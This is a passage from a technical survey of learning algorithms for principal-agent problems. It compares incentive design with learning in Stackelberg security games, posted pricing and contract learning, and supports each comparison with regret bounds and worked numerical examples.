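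Liu and Ratliff's algorithm works in phases of increasing length and handles the movement in several ways:

- When the agent refuses an offer, the principal repeats the last amount the agent accepted. If the agent refuses that too, the threshold has moved out of the range and the search stops.
- The principal pads the resulting offer by enough to cover later changes in the averages. This padding shrinks as the agent gains experience.
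- The principal occasionally pays for arms it has already rejected. An agent who refuses an offer may go to one of these arms, and if it has tried that arm only a few times, each new reward changes the threshold a lot.

The principal also has to compare arms by v_i + μ_i without seeing the agent's averages. For each remaining arm, it offers the agent an incentive of 1 plus its own estimate of v_i, and it adds a small bonus for the arm it is testing. The agent then picks the arm with the largest sum of the two parties' estimates and any bonus. If the agent doesn't pick the tested arm, the principal rejects that arm.

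The regret is of order √(NT log(NT)), which matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. In terms of the order of regret, a principal whose agent learns in this way does almost as well as one whose agent knows its preferences.

The result is weaker if the agent also occasionally ignores the offer and tries another arm. Liu and Ratliff assume that this happens with probability at most a constant times √(log(2t)/t). The principal then repeats each search enough times that at least one is very likely to be free of these interruptions. Because the principal does not know which one, it tests the resulting offers from lowest to highest and moves on when the agent refuses too often. It rejects an arm only if the arm fails most of several tests. These offers need more padding, and regret rises to about N^(1/3) T^(2/3). Whether √T regret is possible for this agent is an open question.

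#### Agents who learn in other ways

Other research replaces these specific rules with a general condition on how well the agent learns. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2025) assumes that the agent has low regret and that the principal cannot commit to its strategy. The benchmark is U*, the payoff per round the principal would get from an agent who always responds perfectly. If the agent's total regret over T rounds is Reg, the principal can guarantee itself at least U* minus a term of order √(Reg/T). With Reg = √T, the shortfall after a million rounds is about 0.03 per round, ignoring constants.

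A learning agent can also be easier to exploit than a perfect one. Lin and Chen show that the principal can sometimes earn significantly more than U* from a mean-based learner, who favours whichever action has done best on average so far. The principal cannot do this against an agent with low swap regret, who could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

When the principal pays for observed arms, it cannot make such gains against any low-regret agent with fixed preferences. Type A can always earn 0.5 per round from arm 3, so a low-regret A averages at least about 0.5. Payments cancel out in the two parties' total payoff, which is at most 1.2 for any arm. The principal therefore cannot average noticeably more than 0.7, which is U*. The gains must come from other problems in Lin and Chen's framework, which also covers Stackelberg games, contracts and persuasion.

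### Agents who look ahead

Assuming fixed preferences is most justified when the same agent returns, but a returning agent also has the most reason to mislead the principal. Scheid and colleagues note that an agent who meets the principal only once gains nothing by doing so. Their algorithm also works with a stream of one-time agents, but only if they all have the same preferences.

In the binary search above, type A gets 0.7 if it accepts the first offer of 0.5. The next offer is then only 0.25, so type A goes back to arm 3 and gets 0.5. If it instead refuses the first offer, it gets 0.5 in that round, but the next offer is 0.75, and accepting that gives it 0.95. Refusing therefore loses it 0.2 in the first round and gains it 0.45 in the second. If type A acts throughout as if its threshold were 0.6, it loses less than 0.3 each time it refuses an offer above its true threshold, and then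 gets an extra 0.3 in every round after the search.

An agent who knows the principal's rewards can get much more from the principal. In an example from Dogan and colleagues' paper on agents who know their own preferences, the agent values three arms at 0, 4 and 3, and the principal values them at 1, 8 and 2. The agent would choose arm 2 without payment, which gives the principal 8. If the agent acts as if arm 3 were worth 9.5 to it, the principal has to pay 5.5 to move it to arm 2. The principal then keeps 2.5, which is still better than the 2 it would get from arm 3. Dogan and colleagues conclude that the principal cannot prevent this in their model, though they think few agents know enough to do it fully.

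*Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* finds a similar divide in a game with continuous types and actions. If the agent considers only the current round, a principal who explores first and then commits to what it has learned can avoid losing money to the agent's private information. The result is more nuanced when the agent also considers future rounds.

#### Waiting before reacting

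Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the principal react slowly. Their agent knows the principal's learning algorithm and discounts the future, valuing a payoff in the next round at γ < 1 times the same payoff now. If the principal waits D rounds before using each response, a misleading response cannot benefit the agent until then, and all the agent's payoffs from that point on are worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) to it now. The agent will therefore give up no more than this amount, ε, in the current round to mislead the principal.

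To achieve a given ε, the principal needs a delay of about (1/(1 − γ)) × log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) rounds. If γ is 0.9, a delay of 70 rounds is enough for ε = 0.01, and 162 rounds are enough for ε = 0.000001.

The agent may still respond wrongly when it loses less than ε by doing so. The principal therefore also needs a learning method that tolerates small errors. In the incentive problem, errors occur only when an offer is within ε of the threshold, so the principal can prevent them after the search by adding extra padding to its offers.

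Combining the delay with binary search gives an idea of how many rounds learning takes, although neither Scheid and colleagues nor Haghtalab and colleagues do this. With γ = 0.9 and a precision of one millionth, the 20 search steps take about 3,240 rounds. The principal can search all ten arms in the same period, since it would otherwise be waiting. If it knows its own rewards, it then only has to pay for the best arm. With γ = 0.99, the search takes about 37,000 rounds, which is under 4% of a million rounds. If the agent does not discount the future, no delay is long enough.

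A simple way to delay an algorithm's response to feedback is to run D copies of it in turn, but this can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues often do better by making offers in large batches and learning from each batch. For a seller learning what price to charge a patient buyer, regret is then of order √T + 1/(1 − γ), up to logarithms, so the buyer's patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. If the principal does not know γ, it can run several versions with increasingly long delays and combine what they learn, though regret then depends more heavily on the agent's patience.

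#### Asking the agent for its type

*Learning to Lead* combines delay with several hidden types. The same patient agent returns every round, but its type is redrawn at random each round from a fixed distribution that the principal does not know. The principal asks the agent for its type, and the agent may lie. The principal sees only the report and its own reward, not the agent's action. It also does not know the agent's preferences, how patient the agent is, or its own average rewards.

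The delay makes lying unprofitable unless the lie barely reduces the agent's immediate payoff. The principal can then use the reports to tell the answers of different types apart, which a plain binary search cannot do. Only the relative sizes of an agent's payoffs affect its choices, so each type's preferences can be represented as a direction, described by a set of angles. The principal finds the angles with a procedure like binary search, dividing the possible directions into sectors and using the reports to see which sectors contain a type. It then matches the angles to recover each type's full preferences. The number of rounds this takes grows as a power of log T.

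For the rest of the game, the principal chooses the arrangement that looks best under favourable assumptions about its own rewards. It considers only arrangements that the agent would follow even if the estimated preferences were slightly wrong, a safety margin that serves the same purpose as padding. The regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that types are drawn at random, so it does not cover types that change in an arbitrary order.

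## Comparison with learning in Stackelberg games

A principal who announces an offer and waits for the agent to react is playing a kind of Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and chooses a best response. As in the incentive problem, a new follower with one of K hidden types may arrive every round. Researchers have worked out what a leader can learn when it sees the followers' types, when it does not know their payoffs, and when several followers respond at once. Liu and colleagues discuss these cases only briefly or not at all.

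### Patrols instead of payments

In most of these games, the leader commits to a probability for each of its m actions. Suppose a ranger patrols either the north or the south of a reserve each day, choosing the north with probability p. Poachers watch long enough to learn p, but they don't know where the ranger will be on a given day. Type A values a catch in the north at 3 and one in the south at 1. Type B has the opposite values, and a poacher who meets the ranger gets nothing. Type A therefore goes north until p reaches 0.75, and type B goes north only while p is below 0.25. The reserve loses 1 when a poacher is undisturbed in the north and 0.5 when a poacher is undisturbed in the south.

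| Chance of patrolling the north | Type A goes | Expected loss from A | Type B goes | Expected loss from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | north | 0.75 | south | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | north | 0.5 | south | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | north | 0.25 | south | 0.375 |

Type B is indifferent at 0.25 and type A at 0.75. The table follows the usual assumption that an indifferent follower does what is better for the leader. Between these two values, the park's average loss changes at a constant rate, so one of the two is always best, 0.75 if more than a third of poachers are type A and 0.25 if fewer are. A ranger who doesn't know the proportion has the same kind of problem as the principal choosing between offers of 0.3 and 0.6.

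The leader's probabilities must add up to 1, so more patrols in the north mean fewer in the south, whereas a principal can raise one payment without lowering another. The principal pays for an arm only if the agent takes it, and the agent then gains exactly what the principal loses. The ranger's losses and the poachers' gains are not linked in this way. The leader also has more to learn, because a follower with n actions has a separate payoff for each combination of its own action and one of the leader's m actions, which makes m × n numbers, whereas N preferences describe an agent completely.

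Some results still carry over. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* that their theorems also hold when the leader chooses from any closed, bounded, convex set and all payoffs are linear in its choice, apart from constants. Payments on several arms meet these conditions, since the agent's payoff is μ_i + π_i and the principal's is v_i − π_i. Single-arm incentives do not, because the set of allowed offers is not convex. For example, the midpoint between paying 0.4 on arm 1 and paying 0.4 on arm 2 is paying 0.2 on each, which is not a single-arm offer.

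### One unknown follower

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009) studied a leader facing a single follower with unknown payoffs. As Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) recount in *Commitment Without Regrets*, the leader learns these payoffs by trying strategies and observing the follower's responses. The strategies that lead to a given response form a region with flat sides. If two strategies lead to different responses, binary search along the line between them finds a point where the response changes. Because the sides are flat, m − 1 such points in general position determine the whole boundary.

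The number of boundaries can be very large. Bollini and colleagues use a later version of this search, by Bacchiocchi and colleagues, whose bound on the number of trials includes the binomial coefficient C(m + n, m), which is about 1.4 × 10^11 when each side has 20 actions. Bollini and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Peng and colleagues that some exponential growth in m is unavoidable, even with a single follower. In Scheid and colleagues' model, by contrast, the principal needs only 20 rounds per arm to find an agent's thresholds to within a millionth. The boundary between any two arms depends only on the difference between their payments, so one point on a boundary determines the rest of it.

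Letchford and colleagues also extended their method to several follower types drawn from a known distribution. The leader repeats each strategy until the type it is studying turns up, so it has to observe each follower's type.

### Attackers from a known list

The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshals Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police have used algorithms that compute the best patrols against attackers with known preferences. But the estimates of those preferences, which come from risk analysts and past data, are very uncertain. Balcan and colleagues (2015) therefore studied a defender of n targets who faces attackers in an arbitrary order. The defender knows how each of K possible attacker types would respond to any patrol strategy but not which type comes next.

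As in the incentive problem, the best fixed strategy lies at, or arbitrarily close to, a corner of a region in which every type's response stays the same. With ten targets and five types, there may be about 10^37 corners. If the defender sees each attacker's type afterwards, it can calculate what every corner would have earned and run an algorithm such as exponential weights over all of them. Regret depends on the logarithm of the number of corners, which is only about 85 here. Ignoring constants, regret is about 9,200 over a million rounds. Balcan and colleagues state a general bound of order √(T n²K log(nK)).

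The defender has to pick a corner at random and then let the attackers see which one it picked. This is different from committing to the average of the corners. If a ranger tosses a coin to choose between always patrolling the north and always patrolling the south, poachers who see the result go to the other side. They would have to guess if the ranger committed to patrolling each side with probability p = 0.5.

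#### Estimating the mix of types from a few tests

A defender who sees only which target was attacked cannot calculate what the other strategies would have earned. Trying every corner is out of the question, but the payoffs of all the corners depend on the same K numbers, the shares of each type among the attackers. Suppose a poacher of type C, who values both areas equally, joins the example and goes north until p reaches 0.5. The ranger can learn the shares of all three types from three tests:

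| Test | Probability of patrolling the north | What the ranger checks | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | poacher goes north | share of A |
| 2 | 0.4 | poacher goes south | share of B |
| 3 | 0.4 | poacher goes north | share of A and C together |

The share of C is the third result minus the first. To predict losses in the south at p = 0.6, the ranger needs the combined share of B and C, which is the second result plus the third minus the first.

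Tests like these form a barycentric spanner. Each test measures the combined share of some group of types, and the defender can calculate the share of any group it might need as a weighted sum of the results, with every weight between −1 and 1. Awerbuch and Kleinberg proved that a suitable set always exists and needs at most K tests. The limit on the weights matters because each result is noisy. A badly chosen set of tests could still determine the shares, but only with large weights that amplify the noise.

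Balcan and colleagues divide the T rounds into blocks and run each test once per block, in a random round. A test then succeeds with probability equal to its group's share of that block. A single block can give an impossible estimate, such as a share of −1 for C when the first test succeeds and the other two fail. But the estimates are correct on average, and the defender passes them to the same algorithm it would use if it saw the types.

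More blocks give the algorithm more estimates to learn from but use more rounds for testing. The best number of blocks is about T^(2/3), ignoring other factors, and the regret bound is of order T^(2/3) nK log^(1/3)(nK). The factor nK seems too small, because Balcan and colleagues derive it from a regret bound that grows with the square root of the range of the estimated losses. Doubling every loss doubles the regret, so that bound should grow in proportion to the range. With this change, the same argument gives (nK)^(4/3) instead of nK, and the T^(2/3) rate stays the same.

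Neither version guarantees much in practice. With ten targets and five types, even the smaller one brings the average loss down to 0.1 only after about 490 million rounds, ignoring constants. The linear-bandit method of Bernasconi et al. (2023) gets an estimate from every round, so it needs no separate test rounds, and its regret grows only as √T.

With the spanner method, the defender needs to watch only one target during each test, which suits a reserve too big to monitor all at once. A defender who sees attackers' types can also choose an algorithm that keeps the same strategy for about √T rounds at a time, so attackers who need time to study the patrols still respond as the theory predicts.

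### When any attacker may come

Balcan and colleagues also show that the defender needs the list of types. In their example, a defender has one guard for three sites. It loses 1 whenever an attacker chooses site 1 or site 3, guarded or not, and nothing if the attacker chooses site 2. The defender therefore never guards site 2 and chooses only the probability p of guarding site 1 rather than site 3. Each attacker chooses site 2 if p lies in a certain interval, site 1 if p is lower, and site 3 if p is higher.

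A coin toss decides whether the first attacker's interval is the lower or the upper half of the range from 0 to 1. Each later attacker's interval is one half of the previous attacker's, also chosen by a coin toss. The defender guesses the right half with probability at most 1/2 in each round, so its expected loss is at least T/2. Each interval lies inside all the earlier ones, so a defender who always chose the same value of p from the last interval would have lost nothing. Expected regret is therefore at least T/2, even though the defender sees each attacker's type after the round and knows how every type would respond.

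This needs nearly 2^(T+1) possible attacker types for T rounds. Binary search doesn't help, because the next attacker's interval is always half of the range the defender has narrowed it down to.

A similar sequence defeats a principal limited to single-arm incentives, though neither Liu and colleagues nor Balcan and colleagues make this calculation. Let the principal's rewards be (1, 0.5, 0), as in the problem with D, and start with a range of thresholds from 0.70 to 0.71. In each round, the agent's threshold for arm 1 is the midpoint of the current range, and a coin toss decides whether the agent prefers arm 3 or arm 2. If the agent prefers arm 3, the principal wants it to switch to arm 1, so the range shrinks to its upper half. If the agent prefers arm 2, the principal wants it to stay there, so the range shrinks to its lower half.

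An offer at or above the midpoint moves both kinds of agent to arm 1 and earns at most 0.3, while an offer below it moves neither and earns 0.25 on average. An offer in the final range would have earned at least 0.29 from every agent who preferred arm 3 and 0.5 from every agent who preferred arm 2, or about 0.395 per round. The principal's regret is therefore at least 0.095T, even if it knows how every type responds and sees each agent's type after the round. So the principal's guarantees under adversarial arrivals depend on the list of types being short, as well as on knowing how each type would respond.

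A principal who can pay on several arms does not have this problem. The earlier offer of 0.71 on arm 1 and 0.02 on arm 2 also moves the right agents here, and the principal can still learn by raising payments in proportion to its margins, whatever types arrive. The leader of a Stackelberg game cannot do the same, because it has no payments with which to give the follower a share in the leader's success. In the example with three sites, the defender cannot learn even though it may use any patrol strategy.

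### Changing circumstances

A leader often knows something about current conditions before it commits, such as that an airport is crowded or that animals have moved to another part of a reserve. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Harris, Wu and Balcan, 2024) lets both players see such information, called the context, before each round. It compares the leader with the best policy in hindsight, where a policy is a rule for choosing a strategy from the context.

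They prove that regret is linear when both contexts and followers are adversarial, even if there are only two types and the leader knows exactly how each behaves. In their example, one type always takes action 1, the other always takes action 2, and the leader earns 1 for matching the follower's action. The context is a number between 0 and 1, and the follower is of the first type if the number is above a hidden cutoff. Because there are infinitely many possible contexts, an adversary can keep choosing numbers in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still be, so the leader is right only half the time. A policy that uses the true cutoff is always right.

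The leader can learn if either the followers or the contexts are random. If the followers are random and the leader sees their types, it can estimate how common each type is and choose the best strategy for each round's context. It needs no test rounds because it sees the type whatever strategy it uses. If only the contexts are random, the leader runs exponential weights over a list of policies, one for each possible mix of types. If each type's share is a multiple of 1/T, there are at most (T + 1)^K mixes. The regret is of order √(KT log T) + K.

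When the leader sees only the followers' actions, Harris and colleagues use barycentric spanners again and get regret of order T^(2/3), but only for followers whose payoffs do not depend on the context. Balcan and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction and improve the rate to √T, up to logarithms, by applying the linear-bandit method to a list of payoffs that the leader recalculates for each context. Their regret is of order K√T log T with random followers, and K^(5/2)√T log T with adversarial followers and random contexts. Because of the factor K^(5/2), the second bound is smaller than Harris and colleagues' bound only after about 50 billion rounds for five types and four follower actions, ignoring constants.

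#### Contexts that help to predict the type

In the impossibility example, the context determines the follower's type, but the leader can never learn the rule that connects them. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) studies which families of rules a leader can learn if it knows that the true rule belongs to the family. It defines the Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension, which equals the lowest regret any deterministic algorithm can guarantee, and gives an algorithm that achieves that regret.

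Suppose there are ten contexts and ten types, and each context always brings a different type. The leader has ten actions and earns 1 if it guesses the type correctly. In the first context it guesses at random among ten types and loses 0.9 on average. When a second context comes up, nine types remain, and it loses 8/9 on average. Once all ten contexts have appeared, the losses total about 7.1 on average, and the leader loses nothing after that. If the contexts can take infinitely many values, the total may be infinite, as it is for the hidden cutoff.

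A leader does not always have to predict the follower's type to play well. Balcan and colleagues (2026) construct a game with a hidden cutoff that no one can learn, but the same strategy is best against every type that might appear near the cutoff, so the leader can play perfectly without learning anything. Likewise, a principal benefits from telling two types apart only if the best offers for them differ.

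### Several followers at once

Personnat and colleagues study a leader whose commitment reaches n followers in the same round, as when a web page shows the same discount to thousands of people. The leader knows how each type of follower responds, but not the distribution from which the followers' types are drawn. With 20 followers who can each be one of five types, there are 5^20 combinations of types, or about 10^14. If types may be correlated, that is too many for the leader to estimate the probability of each combination.

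The leader needs only the average payoff of each of its own strategies. When it has few actions, the number of regions within which all responses stay the same is far smaller than the number of combinations of follower types. If the leader sees the types, its regret is of order √(mT log(nKAT)), where A is the number of actions available to each follower. The number of followers appears only in the logarithm. With three leader actions, 20 followers, five types and four follower actions, this expression is about 7,700 after a million rounds.

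The known guarantees are much weaker here when the leader sees only actions. Personnat and colleagues treat each region as one option of a bandit problem and always try the region that looks best under optimistic assumptions. Each response to a strategy in a region helps estimate the payoffs of all the other strategies in it. But this example may have about 4 billion regions, and the resulting bound guarantees an average loss of 0.1 only after about 40 trillion rounds. The bound for an alternative based on linear bandits has a factor of K^n, which is even larger here. It is an open question whether a leader who sees only actions can avoid such factors.

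### Followers with unknown payoffs

When the leader knows every type's payoffs, seeing only actions slows its learning but never prevents it. Bollini and colleagues show that this restriction matters much more when the leader knows neither the payoffs nor how common each type is. They assume that types are drawn at random and that each payoff can be written in at most L bits, so L here measures precision, not smoothness.

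In their example, the leader has three actions, so its possible commitments form a triangle, which a regular grid divides into many small triangles. If the leader's commitment lies in one particular small triangle, every follower takes an action that earns the leader 1; otherwise, followers take one of three other actions, all of which earn the leader 0.

If there were only one type, the leader could infer from that type's response to a miss on which side of the special triangle it had missed, and could close in on the target within a few dozen rounds. But there are three equally common types, whose payoffs differ only in which response goes with which side. For any miss, the three types take three different actions, so the leader sees each action with probability one third and learns only that it has not found the target.

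The leader therefore has to check the small triangles almost one by one. Its best method is to try the grid's corners, since up to six triangles meet at each. If the grid has a million triangles, the leader finds nothing in the first 41,000 rounds with probability at least three quarters, so its expected regret by then is more than 30,000. In the problem of Liu and colleagues, the threshold D lies between 0.7 and 0.71. If D were a multiple of one billionth, a principal could find it by halving that range 24 times, because a greedy agent who refuses an offer would also refuse a lower one.

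Bollini and colleagues state a regret of order 2^(2L) over a horizon of about 2^(2L) rounds, but the exponent depends on how one counts bits. If payoffs are multiples of 2^(−L), the grid has about 2^(2L) triangles. The paper's definition counts the bits of a fraction's numerator and denominator separately, and under it the construction gives only about 2^L triangles. With L = 32, 2^L is still over 4 billion rounds, and 2^(2L) is about 2 × 10^19. In both cases regret eventually stops growing, because a leader with enough rounds can check every triangle.

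#### What seeing the types makes possible

If the leader sees each follower's type, it can tell from a response which way it missed. Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm that works in phases and halves its margin of error ε in each one. A phase has three steps:

1. The leader plays any strategy that is still in contention for about 1/ε² rounds and counts the types. From then on, it ignores types rarer than about ε, because learning about them would take too long and ignoring them costs little.
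2. For each type it has not yet studied, the leader runs the search for a single follower, repeating each strategy until a follower of that type arrives.
3. The leader discards strategies that now look clearly worse than the best one.

The strategies that remain lose at most about 14Kε per round, so a phase of 1/ε² rounds has regret of order K/ε. By the end, ε is about 1/(K√T), so total regret is of order K²√T, plus a second term. If the number of leader actions is fixed, this term is log² T times a polynomial in the numbers of types, follower actions and bits. Personnat and colleagues show that regret of order √T is unavoidable even for a leader who knows all the payoffs.

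Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents*, studied a learner who sees types but doesn't know how they respond. They allow the types to arrive in any order, but they assume that a type's response, such as where a poacher strikes, changes smoothly with the learner's action. The learner keeps a range of plausible responses for every action and type. After each round, it scores each action by the best payoff that any plausible response would give, and it runs exponential weights on these optimistic scores. For several standard kinds of smoothness, regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. In the incentive problem with smooth responses and action feedback, the best possible rate for single-arm offers is T^(2/3). The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Sessa and colleagues assume a stronger form of smoothness as well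 as type feedback.

### When the best commitment is a single point

Seeing the types did not help the principal in the problem with D, where Theorem 2.1 of Liu and colleagues gives linear regret. Bollini and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that some best commitment lies in a region of positive volume, meaning one with some width in every direction in which the leader can vary its strategy.

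If the principal pays only on arm 1, the combination it wants, with As on arm 1 and Bs on arm 2, occurs only at D, a single point with no length. It occurs there because of the usual rule that indifferent followers favor the leader, which makes both types break their ties at D as the principal would like. The algorithm of Bollini and colleagues treats any region without volume as empty, so it would discard the one good offer even after locating the boundary exactly.

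A region with positive volume might still be too narrow to find in time. The limit on the number of bits in the payoffs rules this out. Linear regret for the principal over 10,000 rounds requires a region about 2^(−10,000) wide, and payoffs that differ by so little take at least 5,000 bits to write down. The term in the regret bound that depends on the number of bits then exceeds 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing.

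The problem with D has a single good point only because the principal is not allowed to pay on arm 2. If the principal can pay on several arms, the problem satisfies the volume assumption. Type A then takes arm 1 and type B takes arm 2 whenever the payment on arm 1 is more than D above the payment on arm 3 and less than D above the payment on arm 2. Many offers satisfy both conditions, such as 0.72 on arm 1 and 0.05 on arm 2 when D is 0.7, and the best offer is a corner of this region.

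## Comparison with learning contracts

Learning is usually harder when the principal pays for results because it cannot see the agent's action. In some of these problems, though, a small mistake in one direction always leads to only a small loss, which is not true of the incentive problem. The simplest example is a seller choosing a price.

### Posting a price

A seller offers a song to one buyer after another and can make unlimited copies. Each buyer has a private value between 0 and 1 and buys if the price is no higher than that value. The seller sees only whether the buyer bought. *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*, by Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton, opened up research on this learning problem in 2003, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*. The paper covers buyers who all have the same value, buyers whose values are drawn at random from one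 distribution, and buyers who arrive in an arbitrary order.

When buyers arrive in an arbitrary order, let p be the best fixed price, and suppose the seller charges the nearest lower price on a grid with spacing ε. Everyone who would have bought at p still buys, and the seller gets at most ε less from each of them. Any additional buyers only increase revenue. The seller therefore loses at most εT by using the grid, whoever the buyers are. The grid contains about 1/ε prices, so an adversarial bandit algorithm adds regret of order √(T/ε). Setting ε to T^(−1/3) makes both losses T^(2/3).

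With a million buyers and a price at every multiple of 0.01, the seller loses at most 10,000 by using only prices on the grid. The regret of Tsallis-INF, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues use for smooth responses, adds at most about 40,000, including constants. The total loss is therefore at most about 0.05 per buyer.

Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable in general, even if the buyers' values are random, as Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2018) recount in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*. With random buyers, the seller can do better if its expected revenue, as a function of price, has a single rounded peak. A price δ away from the peak then reduces expected revenue by only about δ², so a coarse grid of prices is enough. Kleinberg and Leighton's grid has about 16 prices for a million buyers, and its regret is of order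 √(T log T).

Learning is fastest when all buyers have the same value. The seller should approach that value from below. Binary search would find it quickly, but every refusal costs the seller a whole sale, whereas a price slightly below the value costs very little. If the seller knows the value lies in a range of width 1/16, it starts at the bottom and raises the price by 1/256 after each sale until a buyer refuses. It makes at most 16 sales, each at most 1/16 below the value, and loses one sale, so the total loss is at most 2. The range is now 1/256 wide, and the next pass narrows it to 1/65,536. Since each pass squares the width, five passes are enough for a million buyers. With T buyers, regret grows as log log T, which *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) gives as the best possible rate.

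Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues study a seller who faces random buyers with K different values and knows neither the values nor K. The seller tests each price on many buyers in a row and compares the shares who buy. If the share drops sharply between two prices, some buyers' values lie between them, so the seller searches that interval more finely. Once the seller has located the common values, it runs a bandit algorithm on them. Regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, which is nearly the best possible even for a seller who knows all K values in advance.

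Unlike the principal in the problem with D, this seller is sure to profit from locating a threshold approximately.

### Why overpaying is safe here

The same argument applies to a principal who buys instead of selling. In dynamic task pricing, a term used by Ho and colleagues, the principal offers a payment p for a task worth v, and each worker accepts if p covers the worker's private cost. The principal earns v − p from a worker who accepts and nothing from one who refuses. If every worker's cost is 0.5 and the task is worth 1, the principal earns 0.49 per worker by offering 0.51 and nothing by offering 0.49.

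Writing u(p) for the principal's average payoff, the property is

u(p) − u(p + ε) ≤ ε.

Paying ε too much costs the principal at most ε, a property called one-sided Lipschitz continuity, but nothing limits the loss from paying ε too little. Assumption 1.1 of Liu and colleagues requires responses to change gradually, which limits the loss in both directions. A grid needs only the one-sided version, because the principal can always round its payment up.

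The property holds in task pricing because every worker attracted by a higher payment would otherwise have earned the principal nothing. This need not be true with three or more arms, as the problem with D showed.

A one-sided condition is also enough for adaptive grids. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (2025) describes an adaptive pricing algorithm that accounts for how much payoffs vary across buyers. In this problem, the ordinary zooming dimension can be 1, which again gives T^(2/3) regret. The algorithm's own version of the dimension is 0 when there are finitely many buyer types, which corresponds to √T regret in the usual formula.

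### Sharing the reward

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share α of whatever the principal gains. The opening example from Dütting and colleagues shows how such contracts work. The agent has three levels of effort, which the principal cannot see, and the result is worth 0, 1 or 7.

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
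| none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| moderate | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| high | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 |

With a share α, the agent expects 4α − 1 from moderate effort and 6α − 2 from high effort. It switches from no effort to moderate effort at α = 0.25 and to high effort at α = 0.5. The principal earns 0.75 × 4 = 3 at the first switch and 0.5 × 6 = 3 at the second. The principal still earns 2.94 at a share of 0.51, but only 2.04 at a share of 0.49.

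Under a linear contract, a higher share gives the agent more reason to care about the expected reward, so it never switches to an action with a lower one. Overpaying therefore loses the principal at most the extra share. Zhu and colleagues use this property to prove regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, for agents whose types are random. The principal tries evenly spaced shares, and the rate does not depend on the number of outcomes or actions.

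They also prove a lower bound of order T^(2/3), which holds even if the same agent returns every round. This is much larger than the log log T regret for a buyer with a fixed value, because an agent with many levels of effort can respond to a rising share in as many steps as many agents with different costs, and because the principal sees only random results. Poiani and colleagues note that if the principal saw its expected payoff instead, regret for linear contracts would be at most of order log log T.

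Linear contracts and posted prices can be the same problem. Suppose a project either succeeds, which is worth 1, or fails, and the agent chooses the probability of success. If the principal keeps a share p, it earns p when the project succeeds, just as a seller who posts a price p earns p when a buyer accepts. A higher p makes both success and acceptance less likely. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) uses this equivalence to extend Kleinberg and Leighton's results to contracts. If the cost function meets a regularity condition, regret is of order √(T log T), and for some distribution of costs no strategy has regret of lower order than √T.

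Even the best linear contract may earn the principal much less than other contracts. In the example, paying 3 for the best result and nothing otherwise earns the principal 3.5, while no linear contract earns more than 3. Dütting and colleagues report that with n actions, the best contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. In the problem with D, a principal who paid a fixed share of each arm's reward could learn the best share, but that share is zero and earns only 0.3 per round. Offering exactly D on arm 1 earns about 0.42.

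### Paying crowd workers for quality

Ho and colleagues were the first to study how to learn contracts that are not linear. In their model, a requester posts a task on a crowdsourcing site along with a payment for each level of quality. A worker arrives at random and decides whether to accept the task and how hard to work. The requester sees the quality of the work but not the effort. A worker's type consists of the cost of each level of effort and the chance that it leads to each level of quality. The requester doesn't know what the types are or how common each one is.

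The requester considers only contracts that pay at least as much for better work. Ho and colleagues describe such a contract by its increments. For example, a contract that pays 0.1 for low quality and 0.4 for high quality has increments of 0.1 and 0.3. They assume that of any two effort levels, one gives a better chance of reaching or exceeding each quality level. Under this assumption, known as first-order stochastic dominance, raising any increment never lowers average quality or average payment.

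That fact lets the requester judge how much payoffs can vary within a region of contracts by trying only its lowest-paying and highest-paying contracts. Suppose there is one quality level, worth 1, and the region consists of payments from 0.4 to 0.5. If 30% of workers accept 0.4 and 50% accept 0.5, then throughout the region the average value is between 0.3 and 0.5 and the average payment is between 0.12 and 0.25. Every payoff in the region is therefore between 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 and 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38. Ho and colleagues call the difference between these bounds, here 0.33, the region's virtual width.

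Their algorithm, AgnosticZooming, starts with one region that contains every contract. In each round it picks the region with the highest plausible payoff and offers one of that region's two corners. It splits regions by much the same rule as adversarial zooming, but it doesn't need a constant such as L because it estimates the variation from the workers' responses. However, it relies on workers arriving at random.

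Regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)) log T, where the width dimension d measures how many wide regions contain nearly optimal contracts. For task pricing, d is at most 1, so regret is of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. If the workers' costs are spread fairly evenly over a few intervals, d is at most 1/2 and regret falls to T^(3/5), up to the same factor.

Ho and colleagues also analyze a case with hidden effort. A worker can choose high effort, which sometimes produces valuable work, or low effort, which costs nothing and always produces worthless work. Only the bonus for valuable work affects the worker's effort, so any payment for worthless work is wasted. A requester who knew this would need to learn only the bonus, but one who doesn't must search over two payments, and a uniform grid with spacing ψ then has about 1/ψ² contracts. The uniform grid's regret is at least of order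 T^(3/4), while AgnosticZooming achieves T^(3/5) log T if the workers' costs are smoothly distributed. Ignoring constants, AgnosticZooming's bound is smaller only after about 500 million rounds, so the theory alone does not show that adaptive grids help with realistic numbers of workers. Simulations with a few thousand workers are more encouraging.

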